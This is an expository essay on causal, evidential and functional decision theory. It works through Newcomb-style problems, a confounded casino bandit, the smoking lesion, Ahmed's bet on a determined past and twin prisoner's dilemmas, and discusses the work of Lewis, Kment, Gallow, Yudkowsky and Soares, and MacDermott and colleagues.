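So far, the agent has done better by ignoring what its own act would reveal, but in Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl's *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (2015), ignoring it loses the gambler money. A casino discovers that whether a gambler is drunk and whether the machine is blinking predict which of two slot machines, M1 or M2, the gambler will go to. The gamblers don't know this. The casino installs machines that detect both conditions and adjust their payout rates accordingly. In the table, an asterisk marks the machine the gambler is inclined to play.

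| | Sober, not blinking | Sober, blinking | Drunk, not blinking | Drunk, blinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0.10* | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20* |
| M2 | 0.50 | 0.10* | 0.20* | 0.40 |

The four conditions are equally common. Gamblers who follow their inclinations win 15% of the time on either machine, the average of the entries with asterisks. The law requires a payout rate of at least 30%. To check this, state inspectors recruit gamblers from the casino floor and assign them machines at random. They measure P(win | do(M1)) = P(win | do(M2)) = 0.30, the average of each row, so the casino passes the inspection.

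Neither set of data favours one machine over the other. An agent that conditions on the records from the casino floor expects to win 15% of the time on either machine, and one that uses the inspectors' interventions expects to win 30%. But a gambler who notices which machine he is about to play and then plays the other one wins 45% of the time, the average of the four entries without asterisks. Knowing about the drink or the lights would not improve his results, because the machine he is not inclined to play is the better one in all four conditions.

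A gambler could work out the 45% from the two sets of data. Half of the gamblers whom the inspectors assign to M1 were inclined to play it anyway, and they win at the 15% rate of the casino floor. The other half win at some unknown rate q. Since the overall rate is 30%,

0.30 = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × q,

and q = 0.45.

Bareinboim and colleagues therefore replace the rule "choose the a with the highest E(Y | do(a))" with

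arg max E(Y_a | X = x),

where the agent searches over acts a, Y_a is what it would win if it did a, and x is what it is inclined to do. This resembles the coach's question about the player who declined to shoot. The agent first uses the inclination as evidence about the hidden conditions, and only then supposes that it acts otherwise.

They tested the rule in simulations of 1,000 plays, repeated 1,000 times, and measured *regret*, the winnings lost relative to an ideal player who always picks the better machine. Ordinary Thompson sampling, which ignores the inclination, had an average regret of about 150, as expected for a player who wins 30% of the time when 45% is possible. Their method, which starts with the records from the casino floor and follows the new rule, had a regret of about 1.

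In a second version of the game, gamblers who follow their inclinations win 40% of the time on M1 and 15% on M2, but under random assignment they win 35% of the time on M1 and 37.5% on M2. An agent that conditions on the records would therefore choose M1, and one that uses only the experiment would choose M2. The best policy is again to play against one's inclination, which wins 60% of the time for those inclined towards M1 and 30% for those inclined towards M2.

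CDT lets an agent use what it knows about itself before it considers an intervention, and Lewis's formula already weights the dependency hypotheses by the agent's current probabilities, so the casino example doesn't show that CDT fails. The problem is the graph, which has a single variable for the machine a gambler is inclined to play and the one he does play. Setting that variable from outside discards the information about his inclination. If the agent gives the inclination its own variable, it can condition on the inclination and intervene on the act. Bareinboim and colleagues also tried this by giving Thompson sampling the inclination as an extra observation, and its regret fell from about 150 to about 11. Most of the benefit came from observing the inclination, and the rest presumably came from starting with the casino's records.

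The casino also shows why Schulte and Poupart need the premise that the agent is transparent to itself. A gambler who learns from his own play is learning online, but he is not transparent to himself, so he still has a hidden confounder. He can remove it by flipping a coin, as the inspectors did, and win 30% of the time, or he can keep track of his inclinations and win 45% of the time.

### The smoking lesion

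Philosophers have long discussed a similar case as an objection to EDT. In it, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes cancer and gives people an urge to smoke. An agent who would enjoy smoking must decide whether to smoke. Most people agree that she should, since smoking doesn't affect whether she has the lesion. EDT seems to advise against it, because smoking is evidence that she has the lesion.

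Suppose half the population has the lesion. The urge affects 80% of those with the lesion and 20% of the others. Of the people with the urge, 90% smoke, and of those without it, 10% do. Half of the people with the lesion get cancer, as do a tenth of the others, whether they smoke or not. The probability of cancer is then about 0.40 among smokers and 0.20 among non-smokers, but if we intervene to make someone smoke or abstain, it is 0.30 either way. An agent who follows CDT will therefore smoke if it brings any pleasure, while an evidential agent who uses the population's figures will abstain unless the pleasure outweighs an apparent 20-point increase in the risk of cancer.

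The philosopher Ellery Eells defended EDT in *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982). On his account, the lesion can influence a rational choice only through the agent's beliefs and desires, and a rational agent knows what these are. She feels the urge (the "tickle" that gives the *tickle defence* its name) before she decides. Given the urge, her probability of cancer is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42, whether or not she smokes, because the lesion affects her choice only through the urge. Smoking therefore gives her no further evidence that she will get cancer, and EDT recommends it. Without the urge, the probability is 0.18 for both acts, and EDT still recommends smoking.

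Eells's agent, like the gambler who notices which machine he is about to play, uses his own inclination as evidence. The agent can infer from his urge to smoke how worried to be, but the urge doesn't change which act is better. In the casino, the payout depends on the hidden conditions and the act together, so the gambler can also use his inclination to decide which machine to play.

Lewis was not satisfied with the defence. He was willing to suppose that fully rational and self-aware agents would never face such a problem, but he thought a decision theory should also guide agents who are only partly rational and may not know their own motives. The gamblers show that this worry is sometimes weaker than it looks, because a gambler who doesn't know why he is drawn to a machine can still notice that he is. The worry remains serious if the hidden cause can affect the choice through a path that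 includes nothing the agent notices.

The defence is harder to sustain in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor relied on an inclination that the agent can feel, then once the agent takes that inclination into account, its choice is no further evidence about the money, and EDT recommends taking both boxes. If the predictor instead modelled the agent's whole deliberation, including any late change of mind, then no inclination the agent notices along the way accounts for the correlation, so its final choice is still evidence about the prediction.

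### Does a careful enough description remove the disagreement?

For some time, Abram Demski defended a more general claim, that CDT and EDT always agree once someone has specified the decision problem in full. He reviews his reasons in *CDT=EDT=UDT*. In the setting he had in mind, the agent's observations influence its epistemic state (roughly, everything it believes), and the epistemic state influences the act. The argument needs three assumptions:

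- The agent knows its own epistemic state.
- The act depends on that state alone.
- Every act has a probability above zero.

The agreement then follows from a result Schulte and Poupart prove. The epistemic state is the only parent of the act and the agent knows its value, so conditioning and intervening on the act give the same answer. The smoking lesion doesn't satisfy these assumptions if the lesion affects the choice by a route other than the epistemic state. When Demski was strict about how to represent a problem, he found it very hard to construct one in which CDT and EDT disagree, unless the problem was so strange that comparing them seemed unfair.

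He later gave up this view, mainly because of a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The small box holds $100. A perfect predictor simulates the agent looking at two full boxes. If the simulated agent takes only the large box, the predictor puts $1,000 in the real agent's large box. Otherwise it leaves that box empty.

An agent that sees two full boxes and believes what it sees can infer that it will take only the large one, since the predictor is never wrong. Taking both then has probability zero, which violates the third assumption. Demski's learning agents never see two full boxes and take both, so they never correct their expectations about what would happen if they did, and may believe anything about it.

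Demski thinks a natural way out is for the agent to allow that it may be the simulated one, in which case the full boxes it sees are not real. But an agent in his original setting conditions on its observations as true, so it cannot represent this doubt. He later favoured a framework that represents the doubt directly, though he no longer endorses the particular direction he proposed.

Demski's old argument and the tickle defence both require the agent to know enough about the causes of its act that the act gives it no further evidence, but not so much that it can deduce the act. If it can deduce the act, the other options have probability zero and EDT can't score them. CDT is less vulnerable to this problem because the truncated factorisation gives a value for do(a) even if the agent is certain not to do a, as long as the remaining factors are defined.

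### Probabilities for one's own acts

The truncated factorisation leaves out the probability of the act, so an agent that uses it to evaluate its options does not need to predict its own decision. Spohn and Levi go further and hold that a deliberating agent should not make such a prediction.

One of their arguments concerns betting. Suppose the walker would give up 5 dollars to leave her umbrella at home rather than take it, and is nearly sure that she will leave it. Someone offers her a ticket that pays 100 dollars if she takes the umbrella. She would pay any price below 95 dollars for the ticket and then take the umbrella. Paying almost 95 dollars would usually be interpreted as about 95% confidence that she would take it, yet before the offer she was nearly sure that she wouldn't. Her price depends on how the prize compares with her preference, not on what she expected to do.

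Another argument is that probabilities for the agent's own choices would be useless to it. The agent chooses by comparing the values of its options, and how likely it is to choose an option should not affect how good that option is.

Levi thinks that an agent can't seriously consider an act that it is certain not to perform. If an agent is certain that it will choose rationally and has worked out which act is best, it is certain that it won't perform any of the others. It would then have only one option and nothing to deliberate about.

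Joyce answers the first argument by faulting the betting method and keeping the probabilities. Włodek Rabinowicz examines the arguments from betting and from uselessness in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002) and concludes that deliberation need not exclude self-prediction. Alan Hájek goes further in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), rebutting several of the main arguments for the ban and arguing that it is rational to assign probabilities to one's options while deliberating. One reply to Levi's last argument is that an agent usually becomes certain of its choice only when it finishes deliberating, and until then it can give every option a probability between zero and one.

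The game with the prize and the frog gives some support to Joyce's side. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to opening each box, and even uses these probabilities to choose, without being harmed by them. Its mistake comes afterwards, when it takes the act as evidence of where the prize is. An agent can avoid that mistake and keep its forecast by treating the act as an intervention. The casino case is less clear. A gambler's inclination predicts his act and is worth knowing, but Levi could reply that an inclination is a present state of mind, and that the gambler may have beliefs about it without having any about what he will finally do.

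Danks connects the dispute to a difference in point of view. An observer would count the outside temperature among the causes of whether someone wears a sweater to work, but the person choosing usually thinks of the decision as free, outside the causal structure that it affects. Danks suggests that Newcomb's problem is difficult because these perspectives conflict. The agent should take both boxes if the choice lies outside the graph, where nothing connects it to the forecast, but only one if it lies inside, because the agent's earlier self is then a cause of both the choice and the forecast. A causal decision theorist can admit that the choice has causes and still cut the arrows into it when comparing options. Someone who objects to cutting them there may prefer to intervene further back, on the decision rule that produces the choice, which may also change the forecast.

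## Betting on a determined past: choosing by counterfactual conditionals

An agent that uses the do-operator doesn't ask how its act came to be different. It cuts the arrows into the act, sets a new value and works forwards. Someone without a causal graph would more likely put the matter in words: "If I left the umbrella at home, I would get wet." This is a *counterfactual*, a statement of what would be the case if something that may be false were true. In 1978 the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper proposed that an agent should score its acts by how probable it finds such statements. With a □→ o as shorthand for "if the agent did a, o would result", their rule is

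U(a) = Σ P(a □→ o) × U(o).

EDT uses P(o | a) instead. In Newcomb's problem, whether this makes a difference depends on whether the agent holds the forecast or its accuracy fixed. Gallow says many people can hear counterfactuals about the boxes as true on either reading. Gibbard and Harper's rule favours two-boxing only if the forecast stays fixed, so it needs a theory of what makes a counterfactual true.

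### The nearest possible world

Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis supplied one. A *possible world* is a complete way that everything might have been. "If a, then o" is true if o holds in the nearest worlds where a holds, meaning those most similar to the actual world. (No possible world contains a contradiction, so this method gives no help with suppositions that are logically impossible.)

The result then depends on which worlds count as similar. On Lewis's 1979 account, as Kment explains it, the nearest world in which the agent acts differently matches the actual world until shortly before the act and then departs from it smoothly. If the laws of nature are *deterministic*, so that the laws and the state of the universe at one time settle its whole history, this departure requires a small violation of the actual laws, known as a *miracle*, after which those laws hold again. The predictor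 filled Newcomb's opaque box or left it empty before any such miracle, so its contents are the same whichever act the agent imagines, and two-boxing yields $1,000 more than one-boxing.

When people evaluate a counterfactual, they also hold fixed some facts about what happens after the act. Kment adapts an example of Dorothy Edgington's, in which you turn down ticket 17 in a lottery and 17 then wins. It seems true that you would have won if you had bought the ticket, even though the draw was random and came later. But if the company had used a second, identical machine, 17 might not have won. Kment explains the difference by arguing that buying a ticket has no causal connection with the draw, whereas the choice of machine does. If he is right, people rely on causal beliefs to judge which world is nearest.

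The rule also assumes that there is a fact about what would result from each act. Gallow describes a bet that costs $100 and returns $1 if a coin lands heads. Suppose the toss is so open that neither "you would lose $99" nor "you would lose $100" is true. Both counterfactuals then have probability zero, so the bet scores 0, the same as refusing it. Lewis's dependency hypotheses avoid this problem because they can specify the chances of each act's outcomes.

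### Two bets on what you were bound to do

Arif Ahmed's bet in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014) raises a problem even when every act has a definite outcome. Let P be the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe and the actual laws of nature together made it inevitable that you would take Bet 2.

| | P true | P false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | win $10 | lose $1 |
| Bet 2 | win $1 | lose $10 |

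In the version Kment discusses, you take Bet 1 by raising your arm and Bet 2 by keeping it down. You are certain that determinism is true and that you can't causally influence the past or the laws. (Ahmed requires only high confidence in determinism.)

Bet 1 is $9 better whether P is true or false. If p is your probability for P, Gibbard and Harper's rule, with Lewis's account of nearness, gives

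Bet 1: 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1

Bet 2: p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10.

Yet everyone who takes Bet 1 loses. If you take it, then the past and the laws made that inevitable, so P is false and you lose $1. If you take Bet 2, P is true and you win $1. Nobody wins or loses the $10. Ahmed and Kment both conclude that Bet 2 is the only rational choice. A two-boxer in Newcomb's problem can hope that the predictor has made one of its rare mistakes, but someone who takes Bet 1 is certain to lose.

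Further thought doesn't change the agent's mind. While it is undecided, with p at 0.5, Bet 1 scores 4.5 and Bet 2 scores −4.5. As it becomes certain that it will take Bet 1, p falls to 0 and the scores fall to −1 and −10. It now correctly foresees that it will lose $1, but still prefers Bet 1 because it thinks Bet 2 would have cost it $10. The score of −1 is what an evidential agent would have given Bet 1 from the start. Fusco's *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory* discusses the general result behind this match, which is that once an agent conditions on doing a, its probability for "if I did a, o would result" equals P(o | a). The score of the rejected act is never corrected in this way.

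The $10 loss comes from the miracle. An agent that is going to take Bet 1 scores Bet 2 by imagining a world with the actual past, in which a miracle makes it take Bet 2. P is about the actual laws, and under those laws that past leads to Bet 1. So P is false in the imagined world, and Bet 2 loses $10 there. The agent rejects Bet 2 because of a loss in a world that violates the actual laws, although it is certain that nothing violates them.

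### The past or the laws

If you had acted differently, you presumably wouldn't have broken a law of nature, and the universe wouldn't have begun differently either. Gallow (2022) points out in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking* that standard theories of counterfactuals must deny one of these claims if determinism is true. Lewis denies the first. Other philosophers, including Cian Dorr, deny the second. On their view, if you had acted differently, the universe would always have been different in microscopic ways that had no visible effect until you chose.

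This second view is called *backtracking*, and it gives the answer Ahmed wants. If you took Bet 2, the past would have been one that leads to Bet 2, so you would win $1. By the same reasoning, Bet 1 would lose $1. The blog post *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)* notes this agreement but adds that Ahmed objects to basing a decision theory on non-causal counterfactual dependence. Some backtrackers, such as Barry Loewer and David Albert, reply in effect that the dependence is causal, and that agents have some control over the microscopic past.

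Kment objects that backtracking fails if the bet is reworded. Ahmed's P concerns the *actual* laws, so it keeps its truth value in a world where the laws are different. Kment's proposition concerns the *actual* past, and states that yesterday's state of the universe, together with whatever laws hold, makes Bet 2 inevitable. A backtracker keeps the laws fixed, so this proposition has the same truth value whichever bet the agent imagines taking. Bet 1 again scores $9 more than Bet 2, but everyone who takes it loses $1.

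Ahmed has another case against miracles, which needs no odd propositions about what you will do. You are highly confident of some deterministic theory L, which is a law of nature if it is true. You can affirm L or deny it, and you care only about speaking the truth. You should surely affirm it. But suppose you would speak truly if you affirmed L. Then L holds without exception in the nearest world where you affirm it, and that world has the actual past. Given L, that past determines that you affirm L. Any world with the same past where you deny L must therefore violate L, so your denial would be true there. So whenever you would speak truly by affirming L, you would also speak truly by denying it. The expected utility of denying L is therefore never lower than that of affirming it, however confident you are that L is true.

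### What causal theorists hold fixed

Kment holds fixed every fact that the decision does not causally affect, including the past and the laws, and does not evaluate an act at worlds where any of those facts is different. Under determinism, only the act you will actually perform is compatible with all of them. So he scores each act on the assumption that the unaffected facts are compatible with it. If they are compatible with Bet 2, then under determinism they lead to Bet 2, so P is true and you win $1. If they are compatible with Bet 1, you lose $1.

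It follows that an agent should use EDT if it is certain that facts beyond its influence settle what it will do, and CDT if it is certain that they don't. If it is unsure, it should take a weighted average of the EDT and CDT scores. In Newcomb's problem, Kment therefore recommends one-boxing to a convinced determinist and two-boxing to someone certain that nothing beyond their influence settles their choice.

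The average leans heavily towards one-boxing. Suppose an agent is equally likely to take one box or both, and thinks the predictor is 99% accurate whether or not earlier facts settle the agent's choice. EDT favours one-boxing by $979,000, while CDT favours two-boxing by only $1,000. Under Kment's formula, the agent should take one box if it gives determinism a probability above about 0.2%. Few people could confidently claim a lower probability, so the theory supports two-boxing less than its even-handed form suggests.

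Kment also disagrees with Ahmed about some versions of the bet on L. Suppose there are three possibilities:

- L is true, and the past leads you to deny it (probability 0.6).
- L is true, and the past leads you to affirm it (0.1).
- L is false, and the laws leave your act open (0.3).

To score affirming, Kment removes the possibility incompatible with it. This leaves 0.1 for L and 0.3 against, so affirming has a 1/4 chance of being true. To score denying, he removes the possibility in which you are bound to affirm, which leaves 0.6 for L and 0.3 against and gives denying a 1/3 chance. He therefore recommends denying a theory that the agent is 70% confident in. In his example the act is no evidence about L, so an evidential agent would affirm L. Kment finds his verdict plausible on reflection, but anyone moved by Ahmed's original case may find it hard to accept.

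Gallow also wants to keep the past and the laws, but he gives up the choice's dependence on its causal past. To work out what would have happened if you had chosen differently, he imagines the choice without that dependence and asks what else would have to change. This is close to deleting the arrows into an act in a causal graph.

Gallow defends the method in cases where an agent has news from the future. In an example from *Decision and foreknowledge*, Santa has given a toy to either you or your sister and a lump of coal to the other. You have a decorative sticker to put on one of the gifts. A reliable oracle, who has seen the future, tells you that the gift you put the sticker on contains the toy. If you hold the oracle's words fixed because they are in the past, it seems that you could get the toy by putting the sticker on your own gift. Gallow replies that you can't hold your whole causal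 past fixed here. Your choice affects what the oracle sees, and what the oracle tells you may affect your choice, so your choice is part of its own causal past. He holds fixed what Santa packed, so if your gift contains coal, putting the sticker on it wouldn't get you the toy.

He thinks the opposite intuition confuses control over one's beliefs with control over the world. Imagine two boxes with identical contents. Each contains $100 if a perfect predictor foresaw that you would take the left box, and $10 if it foresaw that you would take the right. An evidential agent would pay up to $90 to take the left box instead of the right. A friend who could see inside both would think this a waste of money, because the right box contains the same amount.

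Gallow urges similar caution about Bet 1. If you are confident that you will take it and that the payouts are beyond your control, you must also be confident that it pays $9 more than Bet 2. But the friend is less helpful here, because if she knew that P was true, she would also know that you were going to take Bet 2. She could regret that you wouldn't be collecting $10 on Bet 1, but under determinism that would mean regretting that no miracle would occur.

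Other causal theorists reply differently. In *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, McNamara accepts that the standard theory of counterfactuals leads to counterexamples. According to Gallow, his solution doesn't require the relevant counterfactuals to hold either the past or the laws fixed, so in a close variant of Ahmed's bet he gets the same scores as a backtracker. Fusco (2023) defends CDT against a proof by Adam Elga by treating the laws as predictors, which makes the determinism cases more like Newcomb's problem. This will probably satisfy people who already take both boxes.

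### Can an agent choose without causation?

Bertrand Russell argued in 1913 that physics has no place for a law of causality. The fundamental laws of physics relate the state of the whole world at one time to its state at another, in both directions, so they don't pick out one event as the cause of a later one. In 1979 Nancy Cartwright replied that we still need causal laws to distinguish effective strategies from ineffective ones. For example, people with life insurance may live longer because they tend to be richer or more careful, but buying a policy is not a way to live longer.

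van’t Hoff (2022), in *In defense of causal eliminativism*, develops Cartwright's reply into an argument against anyone who thinks that all causal claims are false. Such a person should give every causal claim a probability of zero. If the value of an act depends on the probability that it causes good outcomes, every act then has a value of zero, and taking an umbrella is no better a way to stay dry than leaving it at home.

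She answers that a decision theory can use counterfactuals instead, and needs them anyway to get some cases right. Suppose you want a golf ball to leave the tee and don't care who hits it. If you swing, you will hit the ball and knock Ada's club out of the way. If you don't, Ada will hit it. Swinging would cause the ball to move and not swinging wouldn't, so an agent that counts only what its acts cause would swing. But the ball will move either way, so you have no reason to swing. The counterfactual "if I didn't swing, the ball would still move" gives the right result.

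This works only if van't Hoff can exclude backtracking counterfactuals without appealing to causation, and she uses entropy to distinguish the past from the future. She seems to need more than that distinction to explain Kment's lottery. The draw came after both the refusal of the ticket and the choice of machine, yet it stays fixed when we vary the refusal and not when we vary the choice of machine. Kment explains this by what causes what, so someone who rejects causation needs another explanation.

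Brian Hedden argued in 2023 that counterfactual decision theory is different from CDT and better. In one of his cases, which resembles the golf ball case, two people throw rocks at a window. Gallow replies that CDT has always been counterfactual. He distinguishes *token causation*, as when your throw breaks the window, from *causal influence*, as when whether you throw affects whether the window breaks. If someone else's rock would have broken the window anyway, your throw is a token cause of the damage, but you had no influence over whether the window broke. Gallow shows that the founders of CDT all used counterfactuals or accepted a version of their theory that did, and that they mostly wrote about influence and control. If so, causal decision theorists already had little need for token causation, which van't Hoff's proposal removes from decision theory.

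Hedden also uses a variant of Ahmed's bet, in which P is about whatever past and laws there are. You then cannot take Bet 1 while P is true. Hedden argues that CDT still treats P as beyond your control and so favours Bet 1, while his own theory favours Bet 2. Gallow works out the scores using Lewis's miracles. Bet 1 loses $1 either way. Bet 2 wins $1 if you are going to take it. If you are going to take Bet 1, Bet 2 would lose $10, because it would take a miracle for you to choose it and the laws of the resulting world would not determine your choice. If q is your probability of taking Bet 2, then Bet 2 scores q − 10(1 − q) = 11q − 10, which beats Bet 1's −1 if q is above 9/11. An agent should therefore take Bet 2 if it is already fairly sure that it will. Hedden's theory gives the same scores if it uses the same counterfactuals, so this case gives no reason to prefer it to Lewis's.

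Gallow adds that you might control a combination of two things without controlling either. An experimenter sends two photons towards a filter, which lets a horizontally polarised photon through 90% of the time and a vertically polarised one 10% of the time. She can prepare the pair so that their polarisations always match or always differ. In either case, each photon is equally likely to be horizontal or vertical, and has a 50% chance of getting through. But the chance that both get through is 41% if they match and 9% if they differ. So logic alone doesn't rule out your having some control over the past and the laws together, even if you control neither separately. But the photons reach the filter after she has chosen, and it is harder to see how anyone could have this sort of control over the past and the laws.

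Fernandes, in *A Deliberative Approach to Causation*, thinks these theories don't explain why their counterfactuals should matter to anyone. Lewis allows miracles in the nearest worlds, although we can't perform them, and he chose his standards of similarity to match our intuitive causal judgements. If a man used other standards and claimed he would float if he jumped out of a window, we would need a better objection than that his standards were unusual. Fernandes makes a similar complaint about accounts based on interventions. They explain that causal relations are useful because they give us control, but define control in terms of interventions.

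She therefore uses deliberation to explain causation. On her account, A is a cause of B if and only if an agent's deciding on A for the sake of B, in "proper deliberation", would be good evidence of B. If Tamsin's decision to take her umbrella in order to stay dry would be good evidence that she will stay dry, then taking it is a cause of her staying dry. Knowing about causes is useful, on this account, because it helps people make decisions that are evidence of the outcomes they want. The test is what *would* be good evidence if someone deliberated properly, whether or not anyone does, so causation isn't a matter of opinion.

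Without the condition of proper deliberation, the account would count one-boxing as a cause of the million dollars, because deciding to take one box is good evidence that the money is there. Fernandes argues that when agents deliberate properly, their decisions are never evidence for the past outcomes they may seek, and she traces this to asymmetries of evidence and entropy. The tickle defence suggests how this might work in Newcomb's problem, since an agent that knows its own inclinations may learn nothing more about the forecast from its choice. Ahmed's bet is more difficult because, if you are certain of determinism, deciding on Bet 2 and carrying it out guarantees that P is true, however well you know your own mind. Either you can't deliberate properly about the bet, or taking Bet 2 counts as a cause of a fact about yesterday.

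## Playing against a copy: choosing the output of a decision function

In Ahmed's bet, the laws of nature link the agent's choice to the past. A choice can also match something outside the agent's influence for a more ordinary reason, which is that someone else is reasoning in exactly the same way. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, two players separately choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In the *twin prisoner's dilemma*, the other player is an exact psychological copy of the agent. The twins know that they reason alike from the same considerations, but they sit in separate rooms and can't communicate, so neither has any causal influence on the other's act. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, give the agent these payoffs:

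| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The four payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice replacing the prediction. Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure.

An agent that follows CDT compares do(cooperate) with do(defect). Whatever makes the twins alike, such as a shared upbringing or shared source code, has an arrow into each of their acts. The intervention cuts the arrow into the agent's act but leaves the arrow into the twin's act, so the probability that the twin cooperates is the same for both options. Defecting is worth $1,000 more, just as two-boxing is, so the agent defects. Its twin does the same, and each leaves with $1,000. An agent that follows EDT cooperates, because its cooperation would be evidence that its twin cooperates too.

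### Varying the output

Under *functional decision theory* (FDT), an agent regards its choice as the output of a fixed mathematical function that maps its beliefs, goals and observations to an act. The agent asks what would follow if this function returned one output or another. Both twins compute the function, so their acts match under either supposition. The agent would receive $1,000,000 if the output were "cooperate" and $1,000 if it were "defect", so it cooperates.

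The calculation resembles CDT's more than EDT's. CDT scores an act by E(U | do(act = a)), the expected utility after an intervention on the act. FDT scores it by

E(U | do(F(x) = a)),

where F(x) is the output of the agent's decision function F given its observations x. The agent's graph needs a node for F(x), with arrows into everything that depends on that output. In the twin dilemma, these are the agent's act and the twin's.

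Yudkowsky first set out the idea in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), where he added nodes for the outputs of computations to ordinary causal graphs and represented the agent's decision as one of them. He meant this to formalise Douglas Hofstadter's superrationality, the idea that players who know they are equally rational expect to reach the same answer, and so cooperate. The 2017 paper by Yudkowsky and Soares gave the theory its present name and a definition modelled on CDT's. Levinstein and Soares published a journal version, *Cheating Death in Damascus*, in 2020.

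A causal decision theorist will object that defecting dominates cooperating. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that every method of imagining alternatives has its own version of dominance. Defecting dominates if the agent holds the twin's act fixed, but cooperating is better if the agent holds fixed that both compute the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the causal theorist's supposition to imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336. The comparison explains FDT's position well, but a two-boxer can answer that an agent, unlike a calculator, is supposed to have more than one option.

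### Predictors and genes

FDT and EDT recommend different actions in cases like the smoking lesion. In Yudkowsky's version, a gene makes people prone to fatal throat abscesses and also makes them chew gum. Chewing gum lowers the death rate from 99% to 89% among carriers of the gene and from 11% to 8% among everyone else. Chewing is therefore the right choice, as smoking is in the original case, even though it is evidence of carrying the gene.

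Two-boxers generally think that Newcomb's problem has the same structure as the gum problem. To show that it doesn't, Yudkowsky supposes that an agent can bind itself irrevocably in advance. Before the predictor examines it, even a CDT agent would bind itself to take one box, because this would cause the predictor to fill the box. It would have no reason to bind itself to avoid gum, because doing so wouldn't change whether it has the gene. The test therefore identifies a difference that matters even under CDT, though a two-boxer can accept this and reply that the difference disappears once the predictor has left. FDT extends the difference to agents that have made no such commitment.

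Yudkowsky and Soares call the relevant link *subjunctive dependence*. Two physical systems depend subjunctively on a function if both compute it. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the universe will give the same answer to 6288 + 1048, even if humans built one, aliens built the other, and no common cause explains the match. If both happen to be pink, their colours have no such link, so one could have been green without changing the other. Causal dependence is a special case. If a scribe writes down what a calculator displays, a different display would have led to a different note.

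In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has an accurate model of the agent's decision function, so the node F(x) has arrows into both the forecast and the act. In the chewing-gum problem, F(x) has no arrow into the gene, because the gene does not compute anything about the agent's choice. An FDT agent therefore takes one box, as an EDT agent would, and chews gum, as a CDT agent would.

### A node for the decision rule

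MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, represent all three theories with a single type of diagram, the *mechanised causal graph*. It has the usual variables and, for each of them, an extra node for the rule that governs how the variable responds to its parents. In the hospital's graph, the extra node for treatment would stand for the doctors' habit of treating severe cases more often. For an agent's act D, the extra node is the *decision rule* R, which maps what the agent observes to what it does.

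In Newcomb's problem, R has an arrow into the act and another into the rule by which the predictor makes its forecast. The forecast and the act both have arrows into the agent's utility U. With X for what the agent observes, the three theories score the options as follows:

EDT: E(U | D = d, X = x)

CDT: E(U | do(D = d), X = x)

FDT: E(U | do(R = r)).

When an EDT agent conditions on taking one box, it learns about its own rule, and hence about the forecast and the money. A CDT agent cuts the arrow from R to D, so the act it supposes carries no information about its rule. An FDT agent sets the rule itself, which changes both the act and the forecast. (In the 2017 paper, the agent chooses only the output for its current observation. MacDermott and colleagues treat it as choosing the whole rule, for simplicity.)

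Choosing a rule instead of an act is not enough to make the agent cooperate with its twin, because the result also depends on what an intervention on the rule R means. Suppose the twins are programs compiled from the same source code. If the intervention changes the physical product of one compilation, the code is a common cause with an arrow into each twin's rule, and setting the agent's rule cuts only the arrow into that rule. The twin's rule stays as it was, so defecting again pays $1,000 more. If the intervention instead changes how the code compiles wherever it runs, the agent's rule has an arrow into the twin's, and cooperating pays more. MacDermott and colleagues call a graph of the second kind *logical-causal*.

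A programmer who could edit the source code before either program was compiled would have purely causal reasons to make it cooperate, since the edit would change both programs. The agent deliberates too late to do that. The same concern could arise in Newcomb's problem, where choosing a rule causally changes the forecast only if the predictor's information comes from that rule, as it would if the predictor inspected the finished program. If the predictor had worked from an older copy of the source code, the forecast and the agent's rule would have a common cause, as the twins' rules do, and the agent would again need a logical link between the two.

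Decision theories can therefore differ in two ways. An agent may condition, intervene in a graph with physical links, or intervene in one with logical links. It may also be *updateful*, scoring acts given what it has observed, or *updateless*, scoring rules without conditioning on its observations. MacDermott and colleagues combine these options into six theories.

| Theory | How it scores an option | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin dilemma |
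|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Conditions on the act and observations | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Intervenes on the act, conditions on observations, physical links | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | Intervenes on the act, conditions on observations, logical links | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | Conditions on the rule | One box | One box | Cooperate |
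| Updateless CDT | Intervenes on the rule, physical links | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | Intervenes on the rule, logical links | One box | One box | Cooperate |

The twins observe nothing before they choose, so choosing a rule amounts to choosing an act, and being updateless makes no difference. Only updateless CDT gives opposite verdicts against a predictor and against a copy. Updateful FDT, which was new in 2023 as far as its inventors knew, reverses the arrow from the rule to the act, so that choosing an act logically affects which rule the agent has.

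### When the million is in plain view

The middle column of verdicts concerns Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the case that changed Demski's mind. This time the usual sums are at stake and the predictor is 99% accurate. As before, it fills the large box if and only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would take only the large one. The predictor must forecast how the agent would respond to seeing particular contents. If it simply forecast the agent's act, an agent could make every forecast wrong by taking only the large box if and only if it is empty.

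An agent that sees the million knows that it is there. Taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 and taking one yields $1,000,000, whether the agent conditions on its act or intervenes on it. Both EDT and CDT therefore recommend taking both. But agents who do this rarely see the million. An agent whose rule is to take both boxes whatever it sees can expect

0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = $11,000.

An agent whose rule is to take one box when both are full, and both when the large one is empty, can expect

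0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = $990,010.

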